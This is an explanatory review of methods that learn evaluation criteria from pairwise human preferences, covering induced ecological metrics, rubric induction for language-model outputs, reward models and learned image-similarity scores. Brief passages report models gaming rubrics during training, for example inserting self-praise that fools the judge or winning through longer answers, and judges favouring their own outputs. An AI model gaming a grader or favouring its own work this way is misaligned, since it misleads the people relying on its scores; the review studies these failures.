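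However, the published figures can't come from a single test of five candidates. Without ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings of five items is always a multiple of 0.1, and almost none of the figures are. RMSE's three results (0.167, 0.667 and 0.117) are all multiples of 1/60, rounded to three decimal places. One test of nine candidates or an average over six tests of five would produce such values. In the test with preset weights, nearly all the baseline figures fit a single ranking of ten candidates. The policy's 0.785 and 0.752 fit neither nine candidates nor six tests of five, so they may be averages over some other number of runs. Cheng and colleagues don't mention averaging or report how much the results varied.

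The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a threshold of 0.700 for nine candidates in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The policy would pass for carbon dioxide and for GPP separately, but not for both together. If the figures are averages over several splits of the same 20 predictions, the evidence is stronger than a single test on five predictions, but weaker than several independent tests because the splits reuse the same predictions.

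Beating chance is also easier than beating the other methods. The policy leads the best of them by 0.052 for carbon dioxide, 0.039 for GPP and 0.034 for both. On one test of five candidates, the smallest possible nonzero difference between two methods is 0.1. Without knowing how much the results vary between runs, there is no good reason to think these leads would hold if the experiment were repeated.

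A further limitation is that all 20 candidates are distorted copies of one year at one site. Besides adding random noise, Cheng and colleagues cut the curve into slices and shuffled them, which could put a piece of July in January. They also used magnitude warping, which multiplies the curve by a smooth random one. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020) cautions that this method assumes the random change is realistic. Their fourth method, window warping, stretches or compresses a randomly chosen period, as *Time Series Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2020) explains.

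Real ecological models make mistakes that have physical causes, such as starting the growing season too early every year or reacting too weakly to drought. Experts may readily agree that a shuffled year looks wrong, but we can't infer from that how they would choose between two plausible models.

### The ILAMB test

The third test used real models but no expert judgements. The International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) project compares the land part of climate models with measurements. *The International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) System* describes its open-source software, which modelling centres have been adopting to use during development. According to CMEC's *The International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) Package*, the software covers more than 24 variables and over 60 sets of observations, and scores models on a combination of bias, RMSE and seasonal cycle. Cheng and colleagues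 tested whether APEF could reproduce a ranking based on those three scores. They left out ILAMB's scores for spatial pattern and for variation between years because each of their comparisons covered one site and one year.

APEF learned from seven climate models' predictions at one site, used a second site for validation and was tested on a third. The learned policy reached correlations of 0.750 for carbon dioxide and 0.821 for GPP. TILDE-Q reached 0.857 on both, and Cheng and colleagues say that most traditional metrics also exceeded 0.85. The language model comparing pairs directly reached only 0.607 and 0.392. With seven candidates, the correlation changes in steps of 1/28, so the policy was one step behind TILDE-Q for GPP and three behind for carbon dioxide. The gap is small, but it means that anyone with this target could have used RMSE instead of learning a policy.

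The final policy used only traditional metrics: mean absolute error, RMSE, R-squared and correlation. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a success, and in one respect it is, because the target was a simple combination of error measures and the language model didn't invent elaborate rules about peaks to explain it. This also makes it less likely that the new measures in the expert test appeared just because the model tends to produce them.

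But the policy didn't recover ILAMB's rule. The policy has no separate measure of bias or of the seasonal cycle, and it includes both RMSE and R-squared, one of which is redundant. A policy can therefore reproduce a ranking fairly well while using different criteria from those that produced it. We can check this for ILAMB because its formula is public, but we can't check it for experts when we have only their choices.

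### Learning from experts or knowing the subject

APEF's results could come from the experts' choices, its language model's earlier training, or both. That training presumably included a great deal of text about plants, carbon and time series. For carbon dioxide, RMSE had a correlation of 0.167 with the experts, the language model alone had 0.733, and the learned policy had 0.785. The language model alone therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the policy's improvement over RMSE without using any expert judgements. For GPP, the language model alone did worse than RMSE, so learning from the experts may have contributed more. But mean absolute error, which also involves no learning, came within 0.039 of the policy.

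The obvious missing baseline is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. One could use the 45 pairs formed by the ten training predictions to fit weights for RMSE, correlation, peak timing and a few other standard measures. If that matched APEF, the experts' choices and standard metrics would be enough. Adding the measures the language model suggested to the same regression would show whether they help. In a third comparison, the language model would write a policy from a description of the task, without any expert choices. Cheng and colleagues report none of these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning.

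The language model on its own may also have been at a disadvantage because it received long lists of numbers, while the experts looked at plots. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to score simulation models from diagnostic plots, with no additional training. Today's models are also much stronger than o3-mini. A current model given the plots might reach considerably higher agreement with the experts than 0.733, leaving less for a learned policy to add.

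### What experts can do with a written rule

Experts can read a policy, which is an advantage even if it is no more accurate than a numerical score. Another policy that Cheng and colleagues print awards 1.5 of its 10 points for "derivative consistency", which compares the average change per time step over the whole series. Rises and falls cancel out in this average, so it depends only on the first and last values, although the name suggests a check on the shape of the curve. A flat line would match a normal growing season almost perfectly if the season ended near the level where it began. A reader can spot this flaw in the formula within a minute, whereas it might go unnoticed for years inside a neural network.

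The policy for two variables has similar problems. Cheng and colleagues present it as reflecting the relationship between GPP and carbon dioxide flux, but its formulas score each variable separately and average the results. They omit the base metric's check on whether the two move together. An ecologist might also object that giving no credit for a peak two days out is too strict, because the highest day of a noisy daily curve depends partly on chance. If the flux data count uptake by plants as negative, as is common, the highest value marks a day of strong release rather than the peak of growth.

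These objections lead directly to corrections, such as widening the tolerance to two weeks or restoring the missing check. ILAMB's developers made a similar correction, although people wrote its rules from the start. *ILAMB v2.6 Release* (Collier, 2021) explains that one part of the score favoured the average of all the models "but not for good reasons". Averaging smooths out year-to-year variation, and the reference data also varied too little, so the average matched them better than individual models did. The developers switched that part off.

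They later reconsidered how to score bias. Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence (2023), in *Scoring Changes in the ILAMB Methodology*, proposed dividing the bias at each place by a value that counts as a large error in that type of region:

score = 1 − |bias| / b₉₈, with a minimum of 0

Here b₉₈ is the size that 98% of bias errors in the region stay below, across a selection of earlier models. If b₉₈ is 4 units in a rainforest and 1 in a desert, a bias of 1 scores 0.75 in the rainforest and 0 in the desert. This was meant to make errors comparable across regions. ILAMB's *The International Land Model Benchmarking Package* (2023) offered the new method as an option, and the developers said it would later become the default. Before the change, modellers could compare the old and new scores and argue about the choice of 98%.

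A learned policy could go through the same kind of revision, but Cheng and colleagues don't report asking their experts to read or correct one. Having ordinary code calculate the formulas would also help, because the verdicts would then always match the written rule. A policy that might pick a different winner on the next run would be hard to use routinely in the framework that *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes, which now evaluates climate models automatically as soon as their data appear.

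An expert's corrections also need testing. An expert who widens the timing tolerance may be fixing the language model's mistake or replacing the panel's preference with a personal one. Comparing the old and new versions of the rule on pairs that the panel has judged, but that neither the model nor the expert has used, would help show which. If the panel's choices fit the old version better, the expert can still argue that the panel is wrong, and the written rule at least makes clear what they disagree about.

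## Inducing rubrics for language-model outputs

An email or a research report has no observed values to measure errors against, so we can't grade it with RMSE or the formulas in the ecological policy. People can still say which of two texts they prefer, and a language model can look for criteria that explain their choices. A list of these criteria in ordinary language is called a rubric.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. One answer is a single direct paragraph, while the other is twice as long and brings up language practice sessions, which the user hadn't asked for. The short answer is preferred. The criterion "sticks to the requested content" would explain that choice, but so would "is shorter".

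### From choices to criteria

Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Show a language model a question, two answers and the person's choice, and ask what separates the preferred answer from the other.
2. Collect the criteria from many pairs and merge those that mean the same thing.
3. Keep the criteria that reproduce people's choices, or give each one a weight.
4. Have a language model, called the judge, apply the criteria to new pairs.

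Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024 as Inverse Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, starts with written principles and has a language model judge answers by them. The inverse method starts with the judgements and searches for principles that would produce them.

A computer can calculate RMSE exactly, but a judge must read a text to score how "clear" or "complete" it is. The learned criterion therefore includes the judge as well as the rubric, and a different judge may rank the same answers differently with the same rubric.

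### Auto-Rubric and its 70 pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, which first writes a separate rubric for each pair of answers and checks whether a judge using that rubric picks the answer the person preferred. If not, a language model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times.

Many of these criteria overlap, so the method then picks a varied selection. It turns each criterion into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings, and adds criteria one at a time to make this quantity as large as possible:

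C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

The columns of E are the vectors of the n chosen criteria, I is the identity matrix, and Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.5. For a single vector of length 1, C is 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10.

The process stopped after 70 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. By then it had produced about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. The early stop is weak evidence for that, because C doesn't measure whether a criterion predicts anyone's choices. C also can't exceed 2 for vectors of length 1, so additions matter less as the list grows, even if every criterion is new.

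A better test is how well the rubric works on other data. Xie and colleagues gave it to three judges and measured their average accuracy on four benchmarks of answer pairs:

| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric, human choices | Auto-Rubric, AI choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

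The rubric helped every judge. Showing Qwen3-8B five labelled pairs instead of the rubric lowered its accuracy to 79.3%, so the written criteria helped in a way that examples alone did not. On one benchmark, RewardBench 2, the rubric raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model, which gives a score without any criteria, reached 78.2% when built on the same network and trained on 26 million pairs.

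However, comparing 70 pairs with 26 million is too favourable to the rubric. Qwen3-8B was already right 81.8% of the time on average without one, so its earlier training had taught it most of what it needed. Another reward model from the same family averaged 90.9%, more than any judge in the table.

The last column also raises a doubt about learning from people. Here the 70 or so choices came from a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the human choices added little to what a language model has already learned about good answers.

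### Support Vector Rubrics and the weight of a criterion

Sun and colleagues learn a weight for each criterion as well as its wording. They borrow an idea from margin classifiers, which separate two groups with as wide a gap as possible. The boundary's position depends mostly on the cases closest to it, called support vectors. By analogy, a rubric should come mainly from close pairs, which are also the most informative for the Bradley–Terry model.

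For each criterion i, the judge reads both answers, passes or fails each one, and says which is better. This gives a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25. A difference in pass or fail counts for 1 and the preference for 0.25. The overall margin in favour of the first answer is

F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

where wᵢ is the criterion's general importance and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the question x. A small network sets αᵢ(x) from the words of the question and makes it zero for most criteria, so a criterion about code doesn't affect a question about medicine.

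Suppose two criteria are relevant to the email, with combined weights of 1.2 for sticking to the request and 0.5 for completeness. Only the short answer passes the first criterion, so z is 1.25. Both pass the second, but the long answer is better, so z is −0.25. F is then 1.5 − 0.125, or about 1.4, and the short answer wins.

Training minimises log(1 + exp(−F)) over the pairs, where F is the margin in favour of the preferred answer. This is the Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood with F in place of the gap between scores. The method is therefore close to logistic regression on measured features, except that a language model supplies the features.

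After each round, the method collects the pairs it judged incorrectly or only narrowly got right. For each pair, a language model writes a new answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that would distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on about 36,600 HelpSteer3 examples, then tested the result on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs whose surface features tend to mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge throughout and applied six criteria from the learned bank to each pair.

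| Rubric | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge for each question | 59.0% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| – with criteria from "what makes a good response" | 73.5% |
| – with equal weights | 64.3% |
| – with each answer scored separately | 79.7% |

Asking what separates two answers worked 9.3 points better than asking what makes an answer good. The weights mattered even more, since with equal weights the same six criteria were only about five points better than a rubric the judge wrote for itself. The list of criteria without its weights therefore leaves out much of what the method learned.

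The gain is large because the pairs are unusual. On three more general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric. It lowered accuracy on safety questions from 91.4% to 82.8% on one benchmark and from 83.3% to 72.4% on another.

### A new rubric for every question

Some tasks vary too much for a single rubric. A report on tax law and one on battery chemistry must meet different criteria, and a general rubric may cover little of what matters in either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each research question.

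The dataset contains 5,651 comparisons between pairs of AI-written reports. At least three of sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred report. For each question in the training set, the model generates several weighted rubrics. A judge scores both reports on every criterion, and a rubric receives a reward of +1 if its weighted average is higher for the report the experts preferred and −1 otherwise. The reward also includes a score from another language model for the rubric's coherence and relevance, and a penalty for bad formatting.

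On held-out questions, a general rubric written by people matched the experts' choice 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Rubrics written by GPT-5 reached 60.8%, hardly more than the 59.9% GPT-5 reached by comparing reports without a rubric. The much smaller trained model reached 65.7%. When Lv and colleagues trained it only on the other model's assessment of its rubrics, it reached 61.5%, compared with 64.8% when they used only the experts' choices (plus the formatting check). The human choices seem to have helped here, unlike in Auto-Rubric. But the test set has only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

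Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit. As with the hydrologists, the true limit could be higher, because a rule only has to predict the majority's choice. If the experts were as divided on one pair as on any other, a perfect rule could match about 92% of the majority votes. The limit would be 71% only if they agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. We can't tell from the published figures how much room for improvement is left.

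### Comparing answers or checking them one at a time

The judge in this study scores each report separately, whereas the one in Support Vector Rubrics normally reads both answers together. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters for code, using 3,785 human judgements comparing pairs of programs, including games and web pages, with ties allowed.

| How the judge worked | Agreement with people |
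|---|---|
| No criteria | 60.4% |
| Simple criteria, programs checked separately, equal weights | 47.5% |
| Refined criteria, programs checked separately | 51.2–55.0% |
| Refined criteria, programs compared on each one | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

The rise from 47.5% to 61.8% overstates the benefit of comparing, because the criteria and the way of combining them also changed. With refined criteria in both cases, comparing was better by about 7 to 11 points. That is still a big difference, probably because a checklist only records whether each program passes each criterion. If two programs both draw a correct chart, both pass "draws the chart correctly", even if one chart is much easier to read. The people who compared the programs noticed that difference.

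Checklists don't have to lose this much. Support Vector Rubrics lost only 3.1 points when it scored answers separately, perhaps because it had learned its criteria and weights from close pairs. A checklist is also more convenient, since it can grade an answer without comparing it to another. But a checklist made from comparisons may not carry the same information, so it is worth testing against the original comparisons.

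Even when the judge compared programs on each criterion, it did only 1.4 points better than with no criteria. Much of the remaining gain came from written guidance. Li and colleagues ran the plain judge on the other 20% of the data and had a language model guess why people had voted as they did. Another model then summarised what the judge tended to miss as general advice about people's preferences. Adding this advice to the plain judge, without any criteria, raised agreement from 60.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the full method's improvement.

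### Adding criteria during training

A rubric can also become out of date as developers train a model to score well on it, because the model may find ways of doing so that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that self-praise in an answer, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", often fools the judge.

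OnlineRubrics starts from rubrics written by people and adds criteria during training. For each question, it compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged.

On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, training with fixed human-written rubrics gave a win rate of 46.4%, and OnlineRubrics raised this to 55.0%. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard (52.4% to 56.5%) and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (36.2% to 38.1%). Training with criteria found by looking at one answer at a time gave only 48.1% on AlpacaEval, which again suggests that comparing pairs of answers produces more useful criteria.

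Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer answers. Corrected for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% with fixed rubrics and 30.4% with OnlineRubrics. The 2.4-point gain over fixed rubrics is still worthwhile, but much smaller than the uncorrected gain of 8.6 points.

In OnlineRubrics, a language model rather than a person identifies which differences between answers to turn into criteria, so the added criteria reflect the model's judgement of quality. Rezaei and colleagues prove that a rubric's error in each training step is limited by the total weight of the criteria it leaves out. This supports adding criteria only if they belong to the true standard, and the proof can't establish that they do.

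### A reason or a story that fits

An induced criterion can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. Someone who prefers the shorter of two emails may dislike the extra topics in the longer one or may just like short emails, and a language model can write a convincing criterion based on either reason.

Auto-Rubric's check is weak because it tests a rubric on the same pair that produced it. A rubric that made the judge choose at random would pass half the time, and with three revisions it would have a 94% chance of passing at least once. Xie and colleagues report that more than 90% of rubrics succeed within three to five revisions. Their revisions aren't random, but random ones would pass about as often. Accuracy on new pairs is a much better test of prediction, though a rubric such as "is shorter" would also pass that test if people tended to prefer the shorter output in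 the new pairs too.

Another approach is to check whether learned and human-written criteria fail on the same pairs. On RubricBench the two were almost equally accurate, but on 26.8% of pairs one was right and the other wrong, close to the 28.3% expected if their errors were independent. Random errors by the judge could explain part of this disagreement. Still, if both rubrics expressed the same reasons, we'd expect them to share many more of their mistakes.

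In one of these disagreements, a user wanted help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. The preferred answer was a revised text, and the other was four bullet points of advice. The learned criteria ranked the advice higher because of its clear structure, which was presumably common among preferred answers in the training data. The human-written rubric required a revised text, so it ranked the pair correctly.

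People's stated reasons aren't fully reliable either. For the email, the human-written rubric gave credit for completeness and ranked the long answer first. People may also explain a choice afterwards with whatever sounds sensible. Stated reasons, like fitted ones, are therefore hypotheses about people's choices and need testing.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, warn that rubrics derived from preferences can absorb the biases of particular annotators or models. In their system, a language model writes criteria from the differences between two answers without seeing which one people preferred, so it can't tailor the criteria to justify that choice. The system uses people's choices only to improve a general guide to writing criteria. The drawback is that the criteria depend more on the model's own standards of quality.

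The most direct way to test a criterion is to change whether an answer meets it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes an answer that meets the criterion and edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. If a judge then likes the answer less, the criterion may matter, but the edit may also have damaged the answer in other ways. The paper therefore also has a model write the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. It keeps the criterion only if both answers are better when they meet it.

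For example, a rubric for a multiple-choice question about prime numbers might require the answer to check the options in at least two steps. Removing the steps leaves only "C", which is clearly worse. But an answer that gives a correct reason in one step gains nothing from a second, so requiring two is unnecessary.

Yang and colleagues also added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two language models which version was better. When the models read only the rubrics, they were right in 15% to 40% of cases in five of the six tests, and in 72% in the other. When they compared answers written to satisfy each version, they were right in 65% to 91% of cases. A criterion can evidently look sensible and still make answers worse, so an expert's reading of an induced rubric may not be enough to catch harmful criteria.

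This experiment used language models as judges, so it can't show why people choose as they do. Researchers could test this by showing the original annotators the same edited answers. If the annotators still preferred the email with an added sentence on the same topic, but rejected it when one of its sentences was replaced with an unrelated one of equal length, "sticks to the requested content" would be a much more credible explanation of their choices than "is shorter".

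### Errors of the judge

A rubric with the right criteria can still give wrong results if the judge applies it badly. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade several answers to each of 1,000 questions and compared these grades with ones from language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones.

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. In CriterAlign, the judge favoured the program presented first on 44.4% of criteria and the one presented second on 31.5%. Li and colleagues had the judge assess each criterion again with the order reversed and dropped the verdicts that changed. This evened out the two figures and raised agreement with people by one point.

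Judges can also favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often a judge passes an answer on a criterion the answer fails, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. With programming tests as the criteria, most judges had ratios above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, although such errors were rare because 97% of its verdicts were right overall. Even criteria that a computer can check don't prevent this bias if a language model does the checking.

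On HealthBench, which grades medical advice against criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, after adjusting for how strictly it graded other models. A small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 too many, while the two Llama judges showed no such bias. These figures are approximate because they were measured against the majority vote of five language models. On a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

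Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria. This complicates the advice from CriterAlign, where comparing answers gave better agreement with people. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Pombal and colleagues tested overall comparisons, not comparisons on one criterion at a time. Comparing is probably still better when the judge is unrelated to the models that wrote the answers. If the judge wrote one of the answers, or belongs to the same family as a model that did, it seems safer to have a panel of other models check each answer separately, even if some agreement with people is lost.

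## Reward models and other learned scores

A reward model is a neural network that reads a whole text and gives it one number. Unlike a rubric, it has no written criteria. Its developers train it on pairwise judgements so that preferred texts get higher numbers, and then usually train a second model to produce texts that score well. Researchers build other learned scores in much the same way, mainly to measure the quality of images and translations.

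### Training the scorer, then the writer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to improve a language model's summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. They worked in four steps:

1. Annotators read a post and two summaries of it, and chose the better summary.
2. The researchers took a language model that could already write summaries and gave it a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y.
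3. They trained this reward model to reproduce the annotators' choices.
4. They trained a second language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward.

For a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the third step minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of one judgement, with the network's output as the hidden score. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other, 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, and 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher, so training concentrates on pairs whose scores are close or in the wrong order. Because comparisons do not determine the zero point, the researchers shifted the scores afterwards so that the summaries written by the original posters averaged 0.

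In the fourth step, the reward also includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

π is the second model's current probability of writing the summary, and π₀ is its probability before reinforcement learning. If β is 0.05 and training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the second model's summaries similar to those the annotators compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also discourages the model from writing the same sort of summary every time.

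### Backflips without a formula

Three years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Some of the closest previous work on learning rewards from preferences had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, much as metric elicitation does. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network instead.

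Annotators watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the network's scores for each moment in it. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. A careless answer therefore does less damage than it would in the search for a doctor's threshold.

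The tasks had a known score, which the researchers hid during training and used afterwards to check the results. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true score in eight robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and when people made the comparisons, the program never got past the first level of one game.

The researchers also replaced the annotators with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. After 1,400 of its answers, the robots achieved slightly higher true scores than robots trained on the true score directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned score rewarded the robots earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. A learned score can evidently be a better training target than the measure it approximates, even though it can't be more accurate.

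The method is most useful when no formula exists. Nobody had a good formula for a backflip, but the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour.

### A learned score against ROUGE

The usual fixed metric for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE picked the summary that annotators preferred. It did so about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained only to imitate human summaries. When they came from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than guessing, at about 50%, while the reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time.

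ROUGE's agreement with annotators may have fallen from 57% to 50% partly because the pairs became closer in quality. But the reward models still agreed with annotators 62% of the time, so the choices were still partly predictable, and ROUGE was predicting them no better than chance. The reward models had the advantage of being trained on judgements from the same project's annotators. They also did well on news articles, which were not in their training data. The larger model agreed with annotators on 66.5% of those comparisons, close to the 66.9% agreement between annotators.

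The researchers also used each score to pick the highest-scoring summary from several generated ones. Quality eventually peaked with either score, but with ROUGE it peaked sooner and at a much lower level. In the main experiment, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65% after a correction for length.

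Training the reward model took far more data than the methods for fitting weights. The researchers released 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took annotators thousands of hours. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000, would add about 3.3 points.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes what followed. OpenAI used the same approach in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows general instructions. Other developers replaced many of the human judgements with those of a language model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, removes the separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made that answer, and puts the score into the Bradley–Terry formula. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers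 can often reward correct answers without asking about preferences. Rubrics have become common too, and Google's account of Gemini 2.5 mentions both rubric scores and learned reward models.

### The same data, a different kind of rule

Reward models learn from records of which candidate someone preferred, the same kind of data used for elicited weights and written policies. Like logistic regression, they usually use the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Their last layer also computes a weighted sum of features, but the network learns those features itself.

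| | Elicited weights | Written policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Measures listed in advance | Measures, some proposed by a language model | The whole text or image |
| Fitting | Search for a threshold, or logistic regression | Agreement with the experts' ranking | Usually the Bradley–Terry likelihood |
| Rule | A few readable numbers | Readable formulas and points | Millions or billions of network weights |
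| Judges | Often one person | A few experts | Usually many annotators |
| Main use | Measuring | Measuring | Training another model |

Rubrics fall in between. Support Vector Rubrics, for example, uses the Bradley–Terry loss and has readable criteria, but a language model has to read the whole text to apply them.

Because the network takes in the whole text, it can learn to score a quality that annotators care about even if nobody listed it as a measure. But it can also learn an irrelevant feature that correlates with their choices, such as length, and nobody will see that by reading the network's weights.

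Researchers can still test an opaque rule from outside, but only for faults they think to look for. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in summaries, so that the wrong person was described as doing something, and the larger reward model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. They also had annotators improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it.

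Readable criteria can also leave out part of what annotators respond to. Gehrmann gave several language models the written instructions that annotators had received for deciding whether an article supports a summary. The models' answers correlated with the annotators' at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a network trained on such answers. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while annotators agreed on only 73%.

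The trained network may have learned something sensible that the instructions didn't express. It may also have learned the annotators' habits, while the language models followed the instructions more closely than the annotators did. Measuring agreement with the annotators can't distinguish these explanations.

Using many annotators helps average out individual habits, but it also hides who preferred what, and the reward model may learn a compromise that matches no single annotator's preferences.

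### Image similarity

Squared error has the same weakness with images as with floods. Blurring a photograph changes each pixel only a little, so the error stays small even though people see a large difference. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements to find a measure closer to human perception. Annotators saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the one closer to the original. Each judgement took about three seconds, for a total of roughly 400 hours.

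Their metric, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares images through a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. Inside such a network, each feature map records where a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears in the image. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS as a weighted squared error between these maps:

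LPIPS(X, Y) = Σ w_k MSE(X_k, Y_k)

Here X_k and Y_k are the k-th feature maps of the two images after rescaling, MSE is the mean squared error, and the weights w_k are zero or more. In the standard version, the annotators' choices determine only these weights. The VGG network has 1,472 of them. LPIPS is therefore close to metric elicitation, with a ready-made network supplying the list of measures.

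The table shows how often each measure matched a human judgement, averaged over six test sets. The three networks have equal weights here, before any learning from the annotators.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 63.2% |
| SSIM, a standard formula for structural similarity | 63.1% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
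| Another person | 73.9% |

Just replacing pixels with features therefore closed about half the gap between how often pixel error agrees with people and how often another person does. Learning the weights from about 300,000 judgements added much less. It raised agreement by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on images from real software, such as programs that sharpen or colour photographs. As with Auto-Rubric, most of the agreement with people came from what the network had learned before it was trained on their judgements.

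Zhang and colleagues also used the judgements to train the whole network instead of only the weights. This gave the best results on distortions like those in training, but on images from real software, which mattered most, it did worse than training the weights alone.

### Style transfer

Style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, has no correct answer, so there is no original for LPIPS to compare the result with. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) applied 12 methods to every combination of six photographs or other content images and 12 artworks, producing 864 images. They collected 34,608 votes from 264 people on which of two results better preserved the content, better captured the style and better combined content and style.

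Half the votes compared results for the same photograph and painting. The other half compared results for different ones, which was harder but linked all the images on one scale. The researchers turned the votes into scores with Rank Centrality, which uses a random walk from image to image that is more likely to move to images that beat the current one. An image's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. They then trained small networks on top of VGG features to predict these scores from the photograph, the painting and the result. Their final rule, ASTRA-Score, comes from pairwise judgements but doesn't use the Bradley–Terry loss.

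To test the score, they repeatedly left out one method, one content image or one style, trained on the rest, and compared the predicted order of the left-out images with the order from the votes. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for the overall question.

| Left out of training | ASTRA-Score | Best earlier metric |
|---|---|---|
| A method | 0.667 | 0.356 |
| A content image | 0.793 | 0.545 |
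| A style | 0.658 | 0.525 |

ArtFID, a metric designed for style transfer, reached only 0.109 in the first test. The gap was smaller for preserving content alone, where LPIPS reached 0.586 against 0.718 for the learned score. When a content image was left out, features from DINO, a general vision network, did slightly better than the learned score (0.759 against 0.745). Learning from human judgements seems to have helped most with style, where the existing measures were weakest.

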